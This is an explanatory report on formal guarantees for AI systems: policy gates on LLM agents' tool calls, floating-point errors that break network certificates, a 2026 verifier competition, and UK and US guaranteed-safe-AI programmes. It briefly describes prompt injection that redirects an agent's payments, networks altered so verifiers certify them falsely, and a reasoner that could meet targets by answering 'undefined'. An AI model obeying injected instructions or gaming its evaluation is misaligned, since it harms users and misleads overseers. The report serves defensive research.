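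On income tax, the method was right in only 31 per cent of cases. All four models tested, large and small, had the same score, which suggests that the errors came from the formalised rules they shared. On a workplace conduct policy, the solver did not consistently improve results, because the hard part was judging whether a situation fitted a rule's terms. AWS likewise says that automated reasoning is unsuitable for subjective decisions.

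### Checking actions instead of answers

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to change a booking. If the agent requests a change that breaks a rule, the tool may make it anyway. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that 78 per cent of observed failures on a set of simulated airline tasks were silent, meaning that they left the booking database wrong without raising an error.

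A gate checks each tool call before it runs, much as a runtime monitor checks an aircraft's advisories. This removes one of the two learned translations, because a tool call is already a tool's name and a list of values, but the policy must still be translated into formal rules.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a preprint from the company Corners, reports how often that step fails. A language model drafted rules for an airline and a retailer from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. It found that 37 per cent of the airline drafts and 13 per cent of the retail drafts named real tools but could not work as written. One rule blocked every action until the customer had logged in, including the two lookups needed to log in.

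NOMOS finds such defects without a solver, by comparing each rule with the list of tools and the values they accept. Only 10 of 79 draft rules for the airline and 5 of 53 for the retailer passed all its filters. These checks cannot establish whether a workable rule is sensible. Yu and colleagues replayed old transcripts from a development task and found that a rule that passed the checks would have refused 96 per cent of the relevant calls in successful runs.

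The finished gate greatly reduced violations. The table counts only calls that change data.

| Tasks | Violations without the gate | Violations with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 calls (66.3%) | 3 of 116 calls (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 calls (30.8%) | 40 of 582 calls (6.9%) |

The number of airline calls that broke no rule barely changed, from 119 to 113, and in retail it rose from 423 to 542, so the gate did not achieve its result by stopping the agent from working. On airline tasks, the agent was also significantly more likely to succeed at the same task two, three or four times in a row, though Yu and colleagues do not claim a significant gain for single attempts.

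The airline's policy requires a customer's confirmation before a change, and the size of the reduction depends on how strictly one reads that requirement. Under a looser reading that accepts confirmation for a batch of changes, the violation rate without the gate was 36.8 per cent, and the gate reduced violations 14-fold instead of 26-fold.

Yu and colleagues also summarise two related systems. FORGE, which translates policies into the logic language Datalog, raised the success rate from 58 to 98 per cent, but on only six selected tasks. The four hand-written gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* raised one model's success on airline tasks from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. The systems used different tasks and models, so their results can't be used to rank them.

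#### When the rule permits the wrong action

Gates can also limit the damage from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. In simulated banking tasks, the attacks succeeded 46.5 per cent of the time without a gate. NOMOS applied a rule that allows payments only to recipients the user has named or already paid, and none of 288 attempts sent money to the attacker's account.

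However, in eight of the 288 attempts, the agent made the attacker's payment to someone the user had paid before, which the rule permits. The rule also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill. Without any attack, the agent completed 70.8 per cent of tasks with the gate and 79.2 per cent without it, but Yu and colleagues had too few tasks to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

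Stronger proofs still depend on the rules. *LEANGUARD* (2026) proves that its procedure for admitting tool calls is correct, but only relative to the formal specification and trusted inputs. *Soteria* (2026) verifies an agent's plans against formal rules. Preparing these rules took a few hours for each benchmark, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the generated output. When the researchers later audited their results, they still found rules that were wrong or missing.

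## Verified networks on real hardware and software

Even when the rules are right, a certificate normally describes a network as a mathematical function computed with unlimited precision. A computer keeps only a fixed number of digits and rounds after almost every operation, so it runs a slightly different function. The difference is usually too small to notice, but the certificate is false if rounding changes the answer for even one input.

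### Why the order of addition matters

Double precision, the standard 64-bit number format, keeps 53 binary digits. It can represent 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2 but not 2⁵³ + 1. A computer that calculates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right therefore rounds the first sum to 2⁵³ and returns 0. If it calculates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 instead, it returns the correct answer, 1. In single precision, the 32-bit format that most machine-learning libraries use by default, the same thing happens at 2²⁴.

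Each unit in a network adds up many weighted inputs, and engineers rarely choose the order of the additions. The order depends on the processor, the software library and the batch size (the number of examples the network handles at once). Graphics processors add parts of a long sum in parallel, so the order can change even between two runs on the same machine.

Libraries can also use different formulas for the same layer. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) compared five ways of computing a convolution in one popular library and found that their rounding errors usually differed. The Winograd method, one of the five, is faster than the others but less accurate.

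Rounding can even break a rule that holds by construction. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never falls as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in single precision it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A monotone bearing-life estimator built from SoftSign units could therefore predict a very slightly longer life for a more worn bearing. Maintenance staff would never notice the difference, but the proof of monotonicity would not hold for the program they use.

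### Bounds that miss the computed answer

Many verifiers allow for their own rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the bounds enclose the network's exact output. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this is not enough if a computer may add numbers in any order, because for some inputs the bounds computed in one order do not contain the result computed in another.

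In the sum above, a verifier that computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 from left to right never rounds, so its bounds are [1, 1], but a computer that calculates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ returns 0. Calculating the bounds with unlimited precision would not help, because it would give the same bounds. If the verifier follows the computer's order, it rounds 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³ for the lower bound and up to 2⁵³ + 2 for the upper bound. Subtracting 2⁵³ then gives bounds of [0, 2], which contain both answers.

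When the order is unknown, the verifier can guarantee its lower bound by using the order that gives the smallest result, and its upper bound by using the order that gives the largest. Starting with the largest numbers does not always give the smallest result. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the right order is NP-hard.

One experiment altered copies of a handwritten-digit classifier so that their answers depended on the precision or order of the arithmetic. The copies classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in some computing environments and 0.11 per cent in others. With the same library and graphics processor, one copy failed when it processed images one at a time but worked normally with ten at once.

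The researchers then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the altered networks. In the table, a network counts as missed if the configuration certified at least one of 100 test images as robust.

| The network's answers depend on | Environments in which it failed | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Order of addition (easiest to detect) | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition (harder) | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
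| Order of addition (hardest) | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Precision | One of the two precisions | 10 of 10 |

Every configuration missed at least two networks. In nearly all of these cases the mathematical network behaves normally, so a proof can hold for it but not for the program that implements it. The hardest network never failed in the eight environments, so the evidence against its certificates shows only that a failure is possible.

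### Networks that nobody altered

These tests do not show how often rounding invalidates certificates for ordinary networks. Jia and Rinard had already found false certificates for networks with unaltered weights, but they had to choose the images carefully. They dimmed a natural image until the verifier could only just prove the network robust, then searched the permitted range for an image that the running software classified differently.

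Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how small the permitted range has to be before rounding matters. The certificates in this study compare m, the top class's lead in score over the next, with the Lipschitz constant L of that lead. No change to the image of size ε or less can alter the label if

m > L · ε.

With a lead of 1.2, L = 3 and ε = 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 0.9. Because L is a worst case for all images, the test is conservative, and the extra margin might have been enough to cover the rounding errors.

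For three unaltered image classifiers in single precision, Murray found false certificates when ε was between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Researchers normally certify these classifiers for an ε of 0.14 to 0.3, and a search through ordinary images found no false certificates at those sizes. The search could have missed some, but most of the certificates had margins far larger than the possible rounding error.

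When Murray altered the weights, however, the search found false certificates at the usual ε for 24 of 9,549 certified images of digits, 2.5 per cent of certified images of clothing and 7.9 per cent of certified photographs. The alterations lowered each classifier's accuracy by less than two percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test might not reveal them.

For engineers who train their own network and run it in single precision, rounding is therefore a small risk compared with a wrong specification or a poor model of the world. But rounding is a serious risk for a company that accepts a supplier's network because a verifier certified it, or that lets an attacker choose the inputs.

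The risk also grows as precision falls. In a 16-bit format, Murray found false certificates for unaltered networks at ε between about 0.0004 and 0.009, much closer to the usual range. Some hardware accelerators use 16-bit or even 8-bit formats because they are faster.

### Repairs and their costs

One fix is to verify the program that implements the network instead of the mathematical network. Ordinary software-checking tools can model the exact behaviour of computer arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tried eight of them on 912 pieces of neural-network code in C, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools returned a correct verdict on 11 per cent of the examples and a wrong one on 3 per cent, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

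Some of the code calls library functions such as tanh, whose exact behaviour varies between systems. Giving the tools explicit code for these functions made no visible difference. Most of the tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after the researchers released an earlier version of the test set. A larger version, released in late 2025, has had a smaller effect so far.

Another repair is to keep the mathematical proof but demand a safety margin. Instead of proving h(x) > 0, the verifier proves h(x) > δ, where δ is an upper limit on the difference between the exact and the computed value of h. For a sum of n numbers, rounded to the nearest value at each step, the error in any order is at most

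(n − 1) · u · (sum of the numbers' absolute values),

where u is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision and 2⁻²⁴ in single. For 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ the limit is about 4, and the actual error was 1. For 500 numbers of size 1 in single precision it is about 0.015, far more than the error is likely to be. In a network with many layers, such limits can grow until the verifier can no longer prove anything.

Murray adds such an allowance to the Lipschitz test. In the example above, the lead of 1.2 can shrink by 0.9, which leaves 0.3 for rounding errors in the original image and in every image within ε of it. The new test rejected every certificate that the searches had shown to be false. It takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor, and Murray ran it on a test set of 500,000 cases.

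The test lost few correct certificates, except on the photograph classifier. Measuring that network's rounding errors in double precision before deployment recovered most of the lost certificates. Murray compared the test with GPUPoly, an existing verifier that also allows for rounding, on five image classifiers. In single precision, GPUPoly certified almost nothing on four of the five and was more than ten times slower than the test.

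Murray's method covers fully connected networks whose activation functions, such as ReLU, add no rounding of their own, so it excludes sigmoid and tanh. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, has confirmed the theory, but the certifier is a separate Python program that nobody has verified.

Fixed-point arithmetic removes the dependence on order by storing every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/256. Addition becomes integer addition, which is exact in any order. Multiplication still rounds, but by at most half a step. But a 16-bit number with this step runs only from −128 to just under 128, so the verifier must also prove that no sum leaves that range. Engineers have to convert the network first, and the certificate applies to the converted version. Szász and colleagues mention this alternative but did not test it.

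Engineers can also fix the order of operations and have the verifier follow it. The bounds then contain the computed output, as in the [0, 2] example, if the verifier uses the same precision and rounding rules. The certificate covers only that configuration. A new processor, a library update or a different batch size could change the order, and the engineers would have to verify the network again. Szász and colleagues expect that practical verifiers will need strong assumptions of this kind, because covering every possible environment would take too much computation.

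### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, mostly measures what tools can prove about mathematical networks. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and α,β-CROWN won again. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. According to Ladner and colleagues, its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it had no incorrect results in the main track.

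The table gives the results of the three highest-ranked tools on control and power benchmarks, with proofs before the slash and counterexamples after it.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 186 | 139 / 47 | 139 / 47 | 139 / 47 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 12 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 | 5 / 6 |
| Quadrotor stability | 80 | 68 / 12 | 68 / 12 | 0 / 8 |
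| AC optimal power flow | 69 | 62 / 6 | 60 / 6 | 34 / 6 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 34 / 16 | 32 / 17 | 32 / 17 |

Some verification instances for the ACAS Xu networks originally took days or never finished, but three tools now settle all of them within a limit of 116 seconds each. These instances still check only single advisories and do not replace the collision-avoidance proof from the equations of motion. Seven tools also settled every instance of the bearing-life benchmark.

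The other control networks are small. The quadrotor model has 275 parameters and six inputs, and only two tools proved anything about it. The power networks have up to 680,000 parameters, but the proofs cover only changes around a demand with a known solution. Giraud and colleagues certified networks over a wide range of demands, which is harder.

Current tools still cannot verify networks that recognise traffic signs. The networks in the traffic-sign benchmark restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1. The tools found counterexamples for up to 36 of the 45 instances, but none proved that a network met its specification.

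#### When tools disagree

Eight of the 13 tools had at least one main-track result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such results, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum 58. α,β-CROWN had one, on the benchmark of planted counterexamples that its own team proposed.

A false proof can escape notice when no tool finds a counterexample, as happened with Marabou in 2023. On the vision-transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the benchmark's proposers had removed most instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. ACT had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to supply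 a proof that an independent program could check, although a proof about the mathematical network would still not cover the rounding in the deployed one.

Counterexamples are easier to check, but rounding affects them too. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that came within a small tolerance of violating the property. Two tools could therefore give contradictory answers and both be correct, if one proved the original property and the other refuted the version relaxed by the tolerance.

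Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the permitted range. The organisers then run the network on that input, using an ordinary processor and a fixed version of one library. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and any tool that claimed to have proved the property loses points. If the output falls short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample receives full points, but tools that claimed a proof do not lose points.

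Two tools can therefore give contradictory answers and both score points. In the adaptive cruise control benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 instances, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted 17. Because 34 and 17 add up to 51, α,β-CROWN must have proved at least one instance that Vibecheck refuted and at least one that PyRAT refuted, yet none of the three lost points. A counterexample that narrowly missed being valid would explain this.

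Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the new rules make verdicts reproducible, but that verdicts in borderline cases still depend on the implementation because the reference program also rounds its results. An engineer can run a borderline counterexample on the product's own hardware and software, but the result holds only for that configuration.

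## Public programmes for AI with formal guarantees

In the competition benchmarks, a verifier checks a fixed network against an exact property. A general-purpose AI system has no exact property to check, and its actions affect people, markets and living things that nobody has described with equations. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes certificates for these systems too. Public agencies in the United Kingdom and the United States fund research on parts of this goal.

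### A certificate for general-purpose AI

The proposal has three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification in that model or bounds the probability that it does. Teuber and colleagues' aircraft proof has the same structure, with equations of motion as the world model and "no near collision" as the specification.

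Most neural-network certificates relate inputs to outputs, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues want to relate inputs to outcomes, such as whether anyone comes to harm. To do this, the world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where it cannot be exact, it should allow for more possibilities than can occur.

It should also represent its own uncertainty. Suppose an action has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm under one theory and 5 per cent under another, and the specification permits 1 per cent. If experts give the first theory a probability of 0.9, the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.59 per cent, and the action passes. If nobody can justify those probabilities (Knightian uncertainty), the verifier has to assume the worse theory, so the action fails.

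An AI system can search for a proof, and a simple program of a few hundred lines can check it, so nobody has to trust or understand the AI system.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component separately:

| Component | Lowest level | Intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
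| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They consider a verifier strong from level 8 upwards. At level 8, a test of limited length comes with a bound on how much it left uncovered, and level 9 provides a sound bound on the probability of failure. On these scales, the aircraft proof reaches level 3 for its specification and level 9 for its verifier. As with any certificate, a high level for one component does not make up for a low level in another.

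The examples in this position paper are sketches of possible projects, not experiments. They range from translating software between programming languages to a "climate agent" that would design ways to stabilise the climate without harming ecosystems.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple became the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that started in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. The original plan had three technical areas: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work behind a "gatekeeper" that would release only outputs with a verified guarantee. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

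ARIA invited proposals for applications in fields such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. Nine teams had funding by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA also planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work.

In November 2025 ARIA stopped that competition shortly before applications closed. In the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that commercial models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed.

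In 2026, ARIA made a second cut, dropping the next round of applications to physical systems but allowing existing projects to finish. ARIA explains on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it did so because rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if anyone can use the model without it.

Nora Ammann then succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. Her programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million to the tools and makes cybersecurity the first application. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, and aims instead to make society more resilient.

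The certificates were originally meant to prove that AI-controlled systems, such as a power grid's dispatcher, were safe. Under the new plan, AI agents are to write software together with proofs that it is secure, and a trusted checker confirms the proofs. The software need not contain a neural network.

In HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme, formally verified components such as seL4, a small operating-system core, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the effort of writing formal proofs has grown steeply with the size of the software, and ARIA is testing whether AI can change that.

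ARIA has given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call set out eight-week development cycles, with a separate red team attacking the verified components. A funding notice from Innovate UK Business Connect lists £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each development team. An earlier notice listed £14.2 million for software to store and check the models and proofs, and for interfaces that help people review them.

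ARIA also funds mathematical theory. Its *Funded projects* lists work on supermartingale certificates, which resemble the function that Kong and colleagues use to bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Several of the theory projects have closed.

The programme's achievements in applications are harder to see. ARIA's main example is a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, led by the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test systems. This work is useful preparation, but ARIA does not report a supply chain that runs under a certificate.

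ARIA ended this part of the plan before its main test, so the change of direction does not show that guarantees for physical systems are impossible. But the programme may finish without the demonstration it was set up to provide. Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets.

### Two DARPA programmes

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning in its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme, described in *ANSR*. The programme addresses two weaknesses of current practice: retraining a faulty network may not remove the fault, and a runtime monitor can keep a vehicle safe but prevent it from completing its mission if it switches to the fallback too often.

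DARPA hypothesises that neural networks fail in new situations partly because they lack background knowledge, and that hybrid systems would generalise better. DARPA calls a system trustworthy if it withstands disturbances and attacks, comes with an analysis of several kinds of safety evidence, and is predictable with respect to "some specification and models of fitness". This standard is broader than requiring a certificate, because simulations can count as evidence.

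The research institute SRI received $5.4 million of the funding. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* describes TrinityNS, a framework SRI is building that combines large pretrained models with logic programming. The DARPA and SRI pages describe aims and methods but give no measured results, so they are not evidence for or against the hypothesis.

The newer programme, CLARA, has more specific targets, which its manager, Benjamin Grosof, presented to prospective applicants in February 2026 in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*. He wants to build large systems from many learned and logical parts so that each conclusion comes with an automatic proof that a non-specialist can follow.

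| Measure | Phase 1 target | Phase 2 target |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Fully verifiable, with an error rate no higher than the best existing system's | The same |
| Techniques combined | At least two, one learned and one logical | At least three, two of them learned |
| Computing time | Grows polynomially when the system is used | Also grows polynomially in training |
| Reliability on the whole task | Better than conventionally built systems | The same |
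| Training data needed | Not measured | Less than existing systems need |

The computing-time target is difficult because the time needed to reason with probabilities can grow exponentially with the number of statements. A full table of probabilities for 600 yes-or-no statements has 2⁶⁰⁰ entries. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, 60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440 entries are enough. This saving requires the groups to be independent, and van Krieken and colleagues showed that falsely assuming independence can make a network confident in the wrong concept.

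Grosof also suggests letting the reasoner return "undefined" to save time. Evaluators would have to count these answers in the error rate, or a system could meet its targets by returning "undefined" for the hard questions.

One of his military examples is a rule against attacks too close to a school bus. As with the emergency vehicle that must stop for pedestrians, a proof would cover only what the vision network detects, so the attack could go ahead if the network missed the bus. The target for reliability on the whole task therefore matters as much as the one for verifiability.

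The presentation includes one earlier result, a 2015 pilot in which a rule-based system checked compliance with a banking regulation about 1,000 times faster than the largely manual method, with about 100 times fewer false alarms. The pilot supports the logical half of the plan, but CLARA's difficulty is extending such proofs to learned components. Grosof told applicants to assume a start in June 2026, with 15 months for the first phase and nine for the second. On that schedule, the first full assessment is due in the second half of 2027.

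### Can the world model be accurate enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson disputes the first component of guaranteed safe AI, arguing that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he adds, the available data about starting conditions would rarely be accurate enough for software to derive a strong guarantee.

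Biology is the hardest case for formal guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues give, as one example, a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA using a world model that relates molecular structure to disease. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proposals of this kind require something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can be conservative and state how often it may be wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

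(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For a controller that acts once a second, 1,000 steps take about 17 minutes. With ε = 0.001, the guarantee over that time is only 37 per cent, and reaching 99.9 per cent requires an ε of about one in a million. The formula is sound, but using it to answer a question about modelling takes a great deal of data. To support an ε that small with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about three million independent observations without an error, in conditions like those the system will meet.

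Because human behaviour is hard to assign probabilities to, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people with a set of possible actions. A guarantee that must hold for every action in the set can be too restrictive to use. Suppose a pedestrian stands one metre from the road and could walk at 2 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s needs two seconds to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s², but the pedestrian could be in its path in half a second. To guarantee safety whatever the pedestrian does, the car would have to slow down for everyone waiting at the kerb. If the model excluded sudden steps, the car could drive normally, but the guarantee would not cover a pedestrian who stepped out suddenly.

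They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a model accurate enough for one dangerous plan need not cover everything the system might do, as a certificate requires.

Their last reply is stronger. They argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down for others to challenge. That is a good reason to build world models, though writing the assumptions down does not make any particular model accurate.

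A physical system that did useful work for years under a certificate would be good evidence for the proponents if monitoring showed that the world departed from the model no more often than the certificate allowed. It would count against them if engineers repeatedly had to widen the model to fit what they observed, until the verifier rejected most useful actions. ARIA's cancelled round of physical applications could have provided either kind of evidence.

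### Can anyone specify harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Any measurable substitute for harm is subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once it becomes a target. For example, a system required to keep reported injuries low could do so by discouraging people from reporting them.

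Their answer is to begin with narrow applications, such as a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The specifications for these can be exact. A synthesiser can compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and proving that its software always does so requires no microbiology.

But a slightly altered pathogen may not be on the list, and extending the rule to every dangerous sequence would again depend on the biology that Hatfield-Dodds considers out of reach. Narrow applications therefore avoid the problem of specifying harm without showing how to solve it for a general assistant. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to build verified software, but he says it does not replace work on AI safety. He also says that developers who built only such tools instead of generally capable AI would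 be uncompetitive.

ARIA's red team can test the narrow version of the claim. If attackers get into a component without violating any proven property, the specification or the stated threat model left something out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that this has already happened to some verified systems, which attackers compromised through the physical behaviour of the hardware. If the components resist attack as the teams move from single parts to whole products, exact specifications can cover more than sceptics expect. This evidence would still concern only software security, where "no unauthorised access" is far easier to define than "no harm".

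### Do the proofs scale?

Existing verifiers fail on networks that recognise traffic signs, and general-purpose AI models are far larger. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that strong guarantees of even fairly simple properties of ordinary software require highly specialised labour.

They propose to verify the model's output rather than the model itself. If an AI writes a program and a proof, the work needed to check them depends on the length of the proof, not on how many parameters the AI has. This answers the objection well for code, and ARIA's cybersecurity projects depend on this approach. It works less well for advice or negotiation, where a one-sentence output can have effects that only a detailed world model could predict. In those cases, the difficulty lies in the world model and the specification rather than in the verifier.

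Checking the proof also doesn't show that the AI proved the right thing. Ammann expects that, as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to review. A useful measure for ARIA's teams is therefore the human time spent on each verified component, including that review. The reply succeeds if this time stays roughly constant as the components grow, but not if reviewing specifications takes as long as writing proofs used to.

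Physical systems can use a runtime monitor that switches control to a small, verified backup controller, as in the Simplex architecture. The design is weaker the more often the backup takes over, and DARPA wants its ANSR programme to make takeovers less frequent.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, describes another way to deal with the size of the network. His group trained a network to add numbers, used an automated method to extract the algorithm as Python code, and proved in the verification language Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. He calls it a toy example but takes it as a sign that provable bounds are feasible. He also argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal.

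Addition has a short, exact algorithm and an obvious specification, but recognising a pedestrian may have neither. Extracted code that matched a good vision network's accuracy and was short enough to verify would be strong evidence for Tegmark's approach. If the code for such tasks were much less accurate than the network or nearly as large, the approach would remain limited to problems programmers can already specify.
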